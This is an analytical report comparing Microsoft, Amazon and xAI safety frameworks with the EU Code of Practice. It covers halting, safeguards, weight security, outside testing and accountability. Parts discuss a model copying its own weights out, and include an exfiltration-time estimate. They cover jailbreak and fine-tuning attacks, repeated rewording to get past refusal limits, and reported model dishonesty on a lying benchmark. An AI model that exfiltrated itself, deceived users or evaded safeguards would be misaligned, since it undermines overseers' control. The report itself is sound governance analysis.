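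xAI also considered what to do about a system already in use. If continuing to run the system would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, xAI "may" temporarily shut it down. In the draft, xAI had written that it "would" do so. Stelling and colleagues called the final version heavily hedged, yet still gave xAI 50% for its policy on halting, level with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All the other companies, including Microsoft, received 25% or less. This is hard to square with the wording, since Microsoft promised to pause and xAI only reserved the right to. One possible reason is that the criterion also covered taking a system out of use, which xAI mentioned and Microsoft did not.

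Amazon's promise was as firm as Microsoft's, but it applied only to public release. Measure 4.2 also covers development and internal use.

### Forecasts and outside influence

A forecast gives a company and the AI Office time to prepare. Strong protection against theft can take years to build, so finding out that a model needs it after the model is finished is of little use. Microsoft could, for example, have estimated a 60% chance that it would have a model with high-risk autonomy within 18 months, and listed its assumptions about computing power and training methods.

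Microsoft wrote that the capabilities it tracked could emerge in the "short-to-medium term". Amazon evidently had more definite timeframes in mind. In an appendix, it mentioned designing better security for "the timeframes expected" for capabilities at its thresholds, but it did not say what they were. xAI listed surveys of its employees' projections among the things it might publish, but it had no capability tiers, so it could not forecast when a model would reach the next one.

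The companies mentioned outsiders mainly as advisers and testers. None of the three frameworks addressed whether a government or anyone else outside the company could influence a particular decision to go ahead. This is the easiest gap to close, because a company could satisfy the Code on this point by stating that outsiders have no influence.

### Do the 2026 versions set clearer limits?

In the version of its framework that took effect in June 2026, xAI no longer gives a maximum answer rate, a limit on MASK or a number of deaths. It now refers to risk tiers and safety margins, but does not describe the tiers or state how large the margins are. It also adopts the wording of Measure 4.2 almost exactly, promising that it "will only proceed" if it finds the systemic risks acceptable.

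That promise is much stronger than anything in the 2025 version, but outsiders can't check whether xAI keeps it. Readers could no longer spot a case like Grok Code Fast 1, because they would have no published limit to compare with the test result. The unredacted version for the AI Office may contain the tiers. They would be particularly useful for assessing the risk of cyberattacks. xAI now writes that frontier models with access to tools can already provide "meaningful uplift" in developing exploits and carrying out attacks, so its lower tiers may no longer matter.

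Microsoft left its three tables, its promise to pause and its weighing of benefits unchanged in February 2026. It still has no tiers for loss of control or harmful manipulation, although the Code requires tiers for both risks, even if they are hard to define. Neither company's 2026 framework includes a forecast. Amazon was still using its original thresholds when it assessed Nova 2.0 Lite.

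## Were the promised safeguards and security strong enough?

Amazon came closest to the Code on both safeguards and security. Microsoft promised good results but named few of the measures that would produce them. xAI explained its filters against biological and chemical weapons in some detail, but wrote only two sentences about protecting its models from theft. None of the three said how it would stop a model from copying itself off the company's computers.

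Safeguards limit what people can get from a model in ordinary use, and security stops them from stealing its weights. Safeguards depend on security, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its filters and train it to stop refusing.

### What Commitments 5 and 6 require

Under Measure 5.1, a company's safeguards must be robust enough to withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further on examples chosen to undo its safety training. Samwald and colleagues list eight kinds of safeguard as examples, including cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and opening access gradually. A company can choose among them, but its choice has to suit how it releases the model, since filters on its own servers don't protect copies that people download and run themselves.

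The Code requires a company to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more its decision to accept a risk depends on that safeguard, but it sets no minimum level of robustness. A filter that lets some harmful content through matters far more on a model that outscores virologists than on one that can't answer virology questions.

Commitment 6 starts with a Security Goal, in which the company specifies the attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover:

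- **Outside attackers:** a non-state group roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.
- **Insiders:** people with access to sensitive resources, such as disgruntled employees or industrial spies, and also AI models, including one that copies out its own weights. Accidental leaks count too.
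- **Other expected attackers:** anyone else the company should expect, given what its models can do now and will be able to do. For a very capable model, this could include foreign governments.

Appendix 4 gives 25 security objectives, each with a measure for achieving it. A company may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, but must justify the substitution in its Model Report. It may also phase in the measures as its models become more capable. A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

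The framework itself need only outline all this, including what each risk tier requires.

| | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that withstand attack | Partly met | Met | Partly met |
| Safeguards and security for each risk tier | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Security Goal | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Named measures to protect the weights | Partly met | Met | Not met |

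### Could users get around the safeguards?

Only Amazon addressed both jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Amazon said it trained its models to resist malicious fine-tuning by customers, and its input filters blocked or rewrote prompts meant to bypass the model's safety training. It also removed hazardous material from training data, filtered outputs and had a procedure for fixing reported jailbreaks. If a model crossed a threshold, Amazon would release it only once the safeguards adequately reduced the risk, for example by preventing malicious actors from reliably drawing out the dangerous capability.

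Amazon did not explain how it made models resistant to fine-tuning. Its promise also applied only to models above a threshold, so the framework did not require better safeguards for Nova Premier, even though the model answered 44 biology questions it should have refused.

Microsoft promised that safeguards would bring a model's risk down to low or medium. Its examples of safeguards included training models to refuse, monitoring for abuse, releasing models in phases and giving customers guidance on safe use. Phased release helps against jailbreaks because trusted users may find one before the public can exploit it. Guidance helps honest customers but does not stop an attacker. Microsoft promised to use "robust" refusal techniques but did not mention jailbreaks or attacks by fine-tuning.

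xAI relied on three layers: training its models to refuse harmful requests, instructing them to do so in the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins), and filtering inputs and outputs. Its filters watched for the five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon and replaced the model's answer with a brief refusal.

Layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If refusal training misses one dangerous request in ten and a filter also misses one in ten, together they miss only one in a hundred, provided their failures are independent. But a prompt that disguises a pathogen as a harmless organism might get past both, and shared failures like this would bring the combined failure rate closer to one in ten.

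xAI's limit also left a risk from persistent users, because it allowed a model to answer almost 1 in 20 restricted queries. If each rewording of a request had a 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 rewordings would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Monitoring accounts for repeated attempts would reduce this risk, but xAI said only that it "may" revoke the accounts of people who were actively using its systems in a seriously harmful event.

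Protection against cyberattacks was weaker. xAI relied on its "basic refusal policy", under which models decline requests that show clear intent to commit a seriously harmful crime. Hackers rarely need to reveal their intent, since a security professional might ask for the same code to test a company's network. The framework also listed filters for questions about "cyberterrorism", so it is unclear whether refusals were the only safeguard.

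To reduce the risk of loss of control, xAI trained its models to be honest and to prioritize some instructions over others, and told them in the system prompt not to deceive users. These measures may prevent ordinary dishonesty, but they are poor protection against a model that disregards its instructions, which is the case that matters most for loss of control.

The Future of Life Institute found in *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) that xAI's safeguards were not tied to its thresholds. This is true in the sense that xAI did not specify which safeguards it would add if a model became more dangerous.

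None of the companies showed in advance that its safeguards would be sufficient. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft and Amazon 25% on this point because both promised to retest their models with the safeguards in place. This was the joint highest score among the twelve companies.

### Which attackers did the companies plan for?

xAI claimed that its security was sufficient to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Taken literally, this goes beyond the Code's minimum, because a large criminal organisation could spend far more than EUR 1 million. But "motivated" describes how much an attacker wants the weights, not how skilled or well funded the attacker is. The phrase could also refer to a lone amateur. xAI did not mention insiders, and it excluded governments.

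Microsoft was more specific. For high-risk models, it promised security that would protect against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". The Code's outside attacker, a team of ten professionals with EUR 1 million, could well be a cybercrime group, so Microsoft's promise comes close to covering it. However, the best-equipped groups might still succeed under a promise to stop only "most" of them, and these could include the Code's attacker, which already has major infrastructure.

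Microsoft's promise also applied only to models at high risk or above. Models at low or medium risk received "robust baseline security protection" if they had triggered Microsoft's screening, but Microsoft did not say which attackers this would keep out. The Code allows a company to phase in its security measures, but the Security Goal must cover both outside attackers and insiders for every model subject to Commitment 6.

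Amazon said it had long protected sensitive assets from "both external and internal threats", and described teams that tracked dozens of advanced hacking groups. But it never specified how strong an attacker its frontier models should withstand. Its Security Goal therefore counts as only partly met, despite the detail in the rest of its security section.

### Which security measures did they name?

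Five items from Appendix 4 show how much the documents differed ("no" means only that the document does not mention the measure):

| | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of every place that holds a copy of the weights | No | No | No |
| Encryption of stored weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidential computing | No | Yes | No |
| Background checks on staff | No | Yes | No |
| Isolation to stop a model copying itself out | In part | In part | No |

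The registry is the simplest item and the only one that all three companies left out. A company that does not know where the copies of its model are cannot be sure that it has protected all of them. Researchers often make extra copies for experiments, and these copies are easy to forget. Amazon encrypted such temporary copies but did not describe keeping a list of them.

Encryption protects a model's weights while they are stored or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data while it is in use, even from the people who operate the machine. Amazon said that all its cloud computers for training and running AI models had confidential computing properties, and that its staff could not log in to the underlying system.

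Amazon required background checks for all employees where local law allowed, and monitored access to sensitive files for unusual patterns. Microsoft protected against insiders mainly by letting only core researchers and safety and security teams access the weights of its most capable models. This reduces the number of people who could steal the weights, but does not help establish whether those people are trustworthy.

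The last row concerns the model itself, which the Code counts as a possible insider threat. Amazon ran its training computers in isolated networks, which would make it harder for a model to send its weights elsewhere, but it did not present this isolation as a defence against its own models. Microsoft said that critical-risk models would likely need physical limits in the future on how fast data could leave the networks holding the weights, but it did not describe this as a current requirement. At one megabit per second, for example, a person or a model would need about three months to copy out one terabyte of weights.

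xAI had considered the possibility that a model might secretly copy itself between servers, but it named no measure to prevent this. The only specific security measure in its framework was against distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the outputs of an expensive one. Distillation can spread dangerous capabilities, so the measure is worthwhile, but it does nothing to protect the weights.

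### How far did Amazon rely on its existing cloud security?

Amazon said that its security for frontier models would build on practices already in place across the company, which its three-page appendix summarises. They include hardware security tokens for staff, rules requiring two people to approve code changes, and records of physical access to data centres, kept for at least ten years.

Relying on existing security controls is a reasonable way to meet Commitment 6. The Code does not require companies to invent new security for AI, and Amazon had tested its controls while protecting banks, hospitals and governments. It also used mathematical proofs to check that critical components, such as its encryption software, worked as designed. Because of these proofs, Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 50% for evidence that its security was sufficient, the highest score of the twelve. However,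 a proof that the encryption software is correct does not show that an employee with legitimate access cannot leak the model weights.

Appendix 4 of the Code calls for model weights to be encrypted with at least 256-bit security and for the keys to be stored on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip. Amazon used 256-bit encryption but kept its keys in a central service with certified hardware. Amazon can satisfy the Code without changing this system if it prevents unauthorised access to the weights equally well and Amazon explains the difference in its Model Report.

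Amazon promised to apply security measures when a model reached a threshold, but most of the measures it described already applied to everything it did. It wrote that it was designing "more advanced security approaches" for such models but did not describe them, so a reader cannot tell what would change once a model became dangerous. Microsoft's framework was clearer because it listed separate requirements for high-risk models, although those for critical risk were still tentative.

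### Was security the cloud companies' strongest area?

Microsoft and Amazon run the data centres where they train and operate their models and sell secure computing to others, so one would expect them to do well on security. SaferAI's scores for security measures support this. Amazon received 74%, the highest of the twelve companies, and Microsoft received 49%. Anthropic and OpenAI each received 40%, and xAI received 0%.

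The scores were different on whether a company stated how much protection its models needed at each threshold, a question closer to the Security Goal. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, received 90%, Google DeepMind and Meta 75%, and xAI 25%. Microsoft and Amazon, which were better at describing their defences than at specifying what those defences had to withstand, received 50%.

Security was still the area where Amazon came closest to the Code. Amazon named three of the five measures in the table and part of a fourth, while its thresholds and testing schedule had larger gaps. Microsoft, by contrast, came closer to the Code in its promises to draw out a model's full capabilities and to pause if it could not control a risk than in its page and a half on security, which named few specific controls.

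xAI might reply that publishing security details helps attackers. This is a fair reason to withhold network diagrams or the names of particular products. But Amazon published nearly three pages without giving away anything of that kind, and xAI could have said that it encrypted its weights or planned for insiders at little risk. The Code, too, requires the details only in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office.

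### Security in the 2026 versions

xAI closed most of the gap in its Security Goal. xAI now promises to maintain a documented goal that covers sophisticated non-state attackers, insiders and state-sponsored groups, and to review it at least once a year. It bases its security on NIST 800-171, a US standard for protecting sensitive government information, and names encryption of the weights, access based on staff roles, and real-time monitoring to prevent unauthorised transfers. It still does not mention a registry, background checks or its own models as a potential insider threat. Against cyberattacks, it has added filters and monitoring to its refusal training.

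Microsoft changed much less. The security section of its 2026 framework is almost the same as before, and the change log lists no security changes. Microsoft says in a later passage that it uses RAND's security levels as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights, but it doesn't say which level it aims for. It also dropped its reference to monitoring models' written reasoning in the same version that added loss of control to its list of risks.

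## Did the frameworks require outside testing?

Microsoft and Amazon included outside experts in their testing, but neither promised independent tests of every frontier model. xAI described work that outsiders had already done and did not commit to more. None of the three promised independent researchers free access to its models or protection from retaliation. In practice, all three companies used outside testers, though xAI did not name those who tested Grok 4 or its successor, Grok 4.20.

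### What the Code requires

A company that wants to release a model has an interest in finding it safe, and its own testers may share its blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessors bring independent methods and specialised expertise, but that they can only add to a company's internal safety work, not replace it. The Code likewise requires outside tests in addition to the company's own. It sets different duties before release, after release and for security.

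Appendix 3.5 requires a company to have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before it goes on the market. A company that hires biologists to test a model's knowledge of weapons still needs outsiders to test for cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. The evaluators must know the risk, have experience of testing models, keep their systems secure and agree to protect any trade secrets they see. They get access, information and time under the same standards as the company's internal testers. The company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.

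A company can skip outside tests for a risk in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The second is when the company searched early but failed to find qualified evaluators, though it must then count the missing tests as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, that version's written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must publish its criteria for selecting applicants. The exemption for similar models applies here too, but failing to find evaluators does not exempt a company.

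The safety chapter also bars the company from legal or technical retaliation against these evaluators, which would presumably include suing them or blocking their accounts. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. The protection seems to cover only evaluators whom the company has accepted, so someone who finds a jailbreak from an ordinary account may not have it.

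The duty to get independent security reviews is much weaker. Appendix 4.5 calls for regular reviews "as appropriate", and only if the company's internal expertise is inadequate.

Some American states have a lighter rule on outside testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new frontier model. A developer that used no such evaluators could comply by saying so.

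### Who counts as independent?

An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company or its affiliates, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect that freedom.

It is unclear how much money makes an evaluator dependent. The Code expects companies to "procure" evaluators, so a fee alone can hardly disqualify one. But a small firm that earned most of its income from a single developer would have reason to avoid upsetting that developer. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it never makes payment conditional on the results.

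In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI listed METR and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as testers with no financial ties to it. It described Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio as free of governance ties but did not include them in the first list. A strict reading of the Code could therefore exclude some of the industry's most experienced testers.

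Outside testers can also have expertise but lack independence. Microsoft's red team was among the outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. SecureBio helped xAI write the restricted questions that xAI's limit for biology and chemistry depends on. If SecureBio then used those questions to test Grok for xAI, it would partly be checking its own work.

### The frameworks compared

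| | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests before release | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Free access for researchers after release | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| Protection from retaliation | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Outside security reviews where needed | Met | Met | Not met |

Microsoft involved outsiders in its evaluations only "as appropriate". They had to be qualified experts who met relevant security standards, which matched part of Appendix 3.5. But they did not have to be independent, so a contractor that worked almost entirely for Microsoft could have qualified.

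Amazon was firmer about using outside testers but vaguer about how much testing they would do. It stated as fact that "red teaming vendors" test its models alongside its own experts, and that specialised firms and academics help with risks that need particular knowledge. It is reasonable to expect some outside testing of each frontier model from this, but expert red-teaming was one of several methods Amazon listed, and it did not promise to use every method for every risk. It also set no standard for the testers' independence and no terms for their access to the models.

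xAI mentioned outsiders more often than its verdict suggests, but mostly in other roles. SecureBio and three other organisations helped it identify the critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, which is advice on where to put safeguards and not a test of a model. The third-party assessments of its models' hacking skills were real tests, but xAI did not name the assessors. While it promised to reassess cyber risks in future releases, it did not promise to bring outsiders back.

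xAI also wrote that it "may" give vetted outside red teams and government agencies unredacted versions of what it publishes. This could help them plan their tests, but reading a document is no substitute for access to the model.

On access after release, xAI still came closest to the Code. Under its framework, xAI "may" allow its models to answer otherwise restricted requests from some trusted users, including third-party safety auditors. This would let auditors see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The framework only partly meets the Code here because xAI did not commit to giving this access and set no criteria for choosing the auditors. Anyone can question Grok on X, but only with its safeguards in place, which shows whether the safeguards work on a given day and little about what the model can do without them.

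Microsoft and xAI both protected employees from retaliation for reporting concerns, but neither extended this protection to outside researchers. Amazon ran bug bounties and a coordinated disclosure programme for people who found security flaws. It could have opened similar channels, with explicit legal protection, to people who tested its models' behaviour.

The Code's duty on security reviews is conditional, so the conditions in Microsoft's framework do little to make it weaker than the Code. Microsoft planned to use third parties "where appropriate" to imitate attackers trying to steal the weights of high-risk models. Amazon pointed to outside reviews of the design of Nitro, the system that runs its cloud computers, and linked to a public report by the security firm NCC Group.

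xAI's framework mentioned no outside security review. If its own security staff are good enough, it may not need one. It does run a bug bounty, which the Future of Life Institute found pays up to $20,000 for conventional flaws such as exposed data. Model behaviour and AI safety issues are explicitly outside its scope, so a researcher who worked out how to get weapons advice from Grok could not claim a reward. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked across harmful biological questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar one in GPT-5.5.

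### Who tested the models in practice?

Amazon gave the fullest public account of how a single model was tested. Nemesys Insights tested Nova Premier's knowledge of biology, and METR reviewed the results on AI research. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* adds that Amazon worked with specialised third parties on chemical, biological and nuclear scenarios and used their findings to improve the model. For cyberattacks, Krishna and colleagues described work by Amazon's own security teams.

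Under Appendix 3.5, outsiders conduct evaluations themselves. METR's role was valuable but different, because it mostly checked work that Amazon had done. Such checks are rare. The Future of Life Institute looked for independent reviews of internal safety tests at nine other companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found none mentioned for their latest flagship models.

Amazon also commissioned outside tests of the finished model, which it described in *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier’s safety*. One tester, ActiveFence, manually ran blind tests through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. These tests covered Amazon's eight categories of responsible AI, such as fairness and privacy. They are useful for customers but provide little evidence of whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

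xAI's record is harder to judge. In late 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4, on terms that compare well with those of its rivals:

| | Outside testers named | Longest access before release | Least restricted version offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | None | More than 5 weeks | No safety training or filters |
| GPT-5 | Nine | 2 to 3 weeks | No safety training or filters |
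| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 3 to 5 weeks | No filters |
| GPT-5.5 | Five | 2 to 3 weeks | No safety training or filters |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Three | 2 to 3 weeks | No filters |
| Grok 4.20 | None | Not stated | Not stated |

The entries for the first five models come mainly from the companies' own answers and documents. If xAI's answer is accurate, Grok 4's testers had more time than the Code suggests and the kind of access it calls for. xAI also reported that it did not log or keep the testers' inputs and outputs, and that it released the version they tested in the final round.

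Without the testers' names, nobody outside xAI can judge whether they were qualified or independent. The testers could also publish their findings only after xAI had reviewed them. Some testers, especially government bodies, prefer to keep their full results private, but a company can usually still name them. Google DeepMind kept its testers anonymous for Gemini 2.5 Pro and named them for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

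xAI's later reports are thinner. The Future of Life Institute found no details of outside testing in the documentation for Grok 4.1. For Grok 4.20, xAI gave unnamed evaluators an early snapshot of the model. They tried to get past its refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risks, and audited it for deception and scheming. xAI mentioned no outside tests of the model's underlying ability to help with weapons or hacking. It measured most of its own results on the final version, which may behave differently from the snapshot that outsiders saw.

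Microsoft has reported outside testing on a larger scale but in less detail. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), it worked over the past year with ten outside firms that have general expertise in AI risks and red-teaming, and with another eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It has agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute that let their experts examine its models, and is building a network of outside red-teamers with 18 universities.

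These figures show that Microsoft now uses outsiders regularly, but they cover all of its AI technology, so they do not show whether any particular model was independently tested for each systemic risk. When Microsoft described the release of MAI-Thinking-1, its general-purpose reasoning model, it mentioned a private preview for selected customers before the public preview in August 2026, but no outside safety evaluators. Customers may well find faults, but few will spend weeks testing whether a model can be made to design a pathogen.

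### How long does outside testing take?

A company that has no external evaluators should allow at least eight weeks before a release to find them and have them test the model. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days, and it suggests another 20 for testing. For a release on Monday 1 December 2025, the company would have had to open its call by Monday 6 October, ignoring public holidays. It would also need time to choose between applicants, sign contracts and fix whatever the testers found.

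Most of the eight weeks need not delay a release, though that is a long time for companies that may release several models a year. A company can hold the public call while it is still training the model. It can also keep agreements with several evaluators and use them for each new model, as Microsoft's arrangements with the two government institutes would allow, in which case it doesn't need a public call.

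The four weeks of testing are harder to reschedule, because evaluators need a version close to the one the company will release. Evaluators who start early may miss abilities that the model gains in its last weeks of training, but if they wait until it is finished, the company has a strong incentive to hurry them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave the outside testers of their 2026 models in the table three weeks at most, so even companies with well-established testing programmes would need to allow more time to follow the Code's suggestion.

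### Are there enough evaluators?

A rough calculation suggests that the total work is manageable. Suppose ten companies each release two models a year that need outside tests, and each model needs a separate four-week test for each of the four specified risks. That makes 80 tests, or 1,600 business days for a testing team. A team that works 230 days a year could do about 11.5 tests, so seven teams could cover them all.

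In practice the work would be spread less evenly. Companies often release models within weeks of one another, a team of virologists can't test for cyberattacks, and major updates need new tests. Companies also often use the same few testers. Apollo Research tested recent models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, while SecureBio and Irregular both worked for OpenAI and Meta. If two of these companies wanted the same team in the same month, one would have to wait or find someone less experienced.

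Google DeepMind had outsiders test Gemini 3.1 Pro for harmful manipulation, including radicalisation and harm to democracy. Few frameworks covered this risk in 2025, so it might seem the hardest one to find testers for. A shortage of evaluators is therefore a weak reason to skip outside testing, though it is a good reason to book evaluators early and train more of them.

### Do the exemptions swallow the rule?

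Under Appendix 2, the exemption for similar models applies only if three conditions hold for each risk. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, and there must be no other known difference or reason to expect a material increase in risk. The company may disregard small gains in capability only if they do not materially increase the risk.

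xAI's models show how this might work. Grok Code Fast 1 scored about half as high as Grok 4 on both virology and hacking, so xAI could have argued that it needed no outside tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks. It could hardly have argued the same for loss of control, because Grok Code Fast 1 lied on 72% of the questions in MASK and Grok 4 on only 43%. Grok 4.20 would have had a weak case even on hacking, where its score rose from 43% to 53%. On a test of interpreting figures from biology papers, it rose from 29% to 66%.

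The exemption will therefore rarely cover a company's most capable new model, for which outside tests matter most. It mainly spares companies from repeating tests on smaller or slightly changed models.

The Code's rule on outside testing has a weakness. Any model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as a reference model without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the company has enough information about it and no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore use an older model that no outsider had tested to exempt a newer one from outside tests. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, one day before the Code was published.

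Small gains can also add up across successive models. If each of ten models scored 2% higher than the last and served as the reference for the next, the tenth would score about 22% higher than the original. The Code requires a wide safety margin for uncertainty in these comparisons, which should stop the chain at some point, but it doesn't limit how many models the chain can include.

The exemption for a failed search is easier to abuse. A company could offer low pay, little access or awkward dates, and then report that nobody suitable had applied. The Code does not specify what terms a company must offer, or how much extra uncertainty it must allow for afterwards. For example, a company that normally accepts a model if up to 20% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task might lower its limit to 15%, or only to 19%.

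The main protection is that a company must justify the lack of outside tests to the AI Office, which can compare its explanation with what other companies managed. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI would find it hard to argue that no evaluators exist, since all three have reported using some.

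## Did the frameworks say who was responsible?

Of the three companies, Microsoft came closest to the Code in assigning responsibility. It identified the people who approve a release and placed its framework under internal audit and board oversight. Amazon named the executives who would be told about a dangerous test result, but nobody to check how they handled it. xAI wrote that it designated "risk owners" but did not give their job titles or powers. The Code suggests having a senior executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or products, but none of the three companies promised to have one.

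### The four responsibilities

Commitment 8 has three measures. A company must define who is responsible for systemic risk (Measure 8.1), give those people adequate resources (8.2) and promote a healthy risk culture (8.3). In Measure 8.1, Samwald and colleagues distinguish four responsibilities:

- **Oversight:** supervising the way the company assesses and reduces systemic risk
- **Ownership:** managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents
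- **Support and monitoring:** helping the people who manage the risks and keeping watch over how they do it
- **Assurance:** telling the board, or a similar independent body, whether the company's processes are adequate

The company must divide these responsibilities among its board, executives, operational teams and any internal or external auditors it has.

The scheme resembles the "three lines of defence", a model for dividing up risk management that finance, aviation and many other industries treat as best practice. In a bank, for example, the head of a trading desk is responsible for the risks the desk takes, a separate risk department monitors them, and internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs. These three lines correspond to ownership, monitoring and assurance in the Code, where the board oversees all three. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of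 AI, has applied the model to AI.

Measure 1.1 explicitly requires a framework to describe this division of responsibility, but it covers resources and culture only under the general description of a company's processes. METR's template had headings for all three.

### The arrangement the Code presumes to be enough

A company can divide the work as it likes, provided the division is clear and suits its structure. But the Code also describes one arrangement in detail and presumes that a company has fulfilled Measure 8.1 if it adopts all of it, as appropriate for its risks:

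1. A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees risk management. An independent council or similar body can do this instead.
2. The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates, and assign parts of the job to the managers below them.
3. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process and carries out risk assessments. This person must not also be responsible for research, products or any other core business that may create systemic risk.
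4. A head of internal audit, or someone similar, provides assurance to the board, with an audit team and, as appropriate, outside help.

There are lighter terms for small companies, which can, for instance, give the oversight job mainly to one board member instead of a committee.

The third item matters most for decisions about releases. It makes sense for a head of product to be responsible for a risk because they can act on it, for example by ordering more safety training or postponing a launch. But they also have the most to lose from a delay. If virology test results are ambiguous ten days before a launch, a head of product has a strong incentive to interpret them favorably, and may do so sincerely. A risk officer with no product to launch has less to lose by asking for another week of tests.

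Separate job titles don't guarantee independence. A chief risk officer whose bonus depends on the share price may be as eager to launch as anyone. Measure 8.3 of the Code touches on this. Its signs of a healthy culture include giving the staff who assess risk enough independence and setting incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.

In a table comparing five companies' frameworks with the Code, the Future of Life Institute says signatories "will" have the separate executive, the audit role and the board committee. The Code itself is more lenient. A company without a chief risk officer can still fulfil Measure 8.1, but it is not presumed to do so and has to show that its own arrangement covers the four responsibilities.

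The law partly determines how different that arrangement can be. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, focuses on Measure 8.1 because it considers that measure most in need of clarification. The study interprets the measure through its wording, context and purpose. It also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, the second of which favours the reading that gives a rule practical effect. It then compares the measure with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

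*Effet utile* would count against a company that gave someone the title of risk officer but no access to test results, because that person could not monitor anything. Proportionality gives small companies some relief, but it seems unlikely to excuse a developer of frontier models from saying who monitors its risks. The study appeared more than a year after the Code and almost three months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so companies could not use it when they wrote their first frameworks under the Code.

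### The frameworks compared

| | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Ownership | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Support and monitoring | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Assurance | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Adequate resources | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Healthy risk culture | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |

Microsoft's two "met" verdicts both rest on one sentence, in which it wrote that its framework was subject to the company's broader corporate governance, "including independent internal audit and board oversight". The sentence firmly places both jobs at the right level. But it doesn't identify a board committee or explain what the auditors examine, so it would not have been enough on its own to qualify Microsoft for the presumption.

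### Who decided at Microsoft?

Microsoft's framework gave the final decision on a release to the "Executive Officers" responsible for the company's AI governance programme. Staff gave them a recommendation and the results of capability assessments from before and after safeguards were in place. The officers also had to judge whether staff had made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do and to reduce its risks. This second duty is useful because a recommendation based on half-hearted tests could look as convincing as one based on good tests.

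The officers' responsibility for AI governance suggests that they are somewhat separate from the teams that build and sell the models, but Microsoft did not bar them from also running a product. It also let them act through "their delegates", without setting a minimum rank for delegates or requiring delegates to come from outside the product teams, so even if the officers were separate from those teams, the people acting for them might not be.

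It is also unclear who wrote the recommendation. If the model's developers did, the officers would hear the case for release from the people who most wanted it. Nobody had the job of arguing against release. OpenAI, by contrast, had a Safety Advisory Group that reviewed the evidence and advised the company's leaders on whether the safeguards were sufficient. The leaders could reject the advice, but a committee of the board could reverse their decision.

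Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer would have been a natural choice for a similar role, but the framework gave this officer only the task of reviewing changes to Microsoft's practices before the company adopted them. Monitoring, as the Code describes it, also includes checking how the company applies its rules to each model. The officer may well have done this under Microsoft's wider governance programme, which is why the verdict on monitoring is "partly met" and would have been easy to improve.

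SaferAI's scoring study gave Microsoft 25% for having a dedicated risk executive. Even that was unusual, since the median of the twelve companies was 0%, which means at least seven scored zero.

### Who decided at Amazon?

Under Amazon's procedure, if a model exceeded a critical threshold, the team that ran the tests had to report this to senior leadership, namely the senior vice president in charge of the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then had to approve the safeguards before deployment, and reviewed their evaluation as part of the decision on whether to go ahead.

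Amazon's reporting arrangement comes fairly close to the Code's idea of ownership, because the head of model development learns of the danger and can act on it. Two people with different jobs also receive the report, so the head of development could not easily hide a bad result. Amazon was more concrete than Microsoft in this respect.

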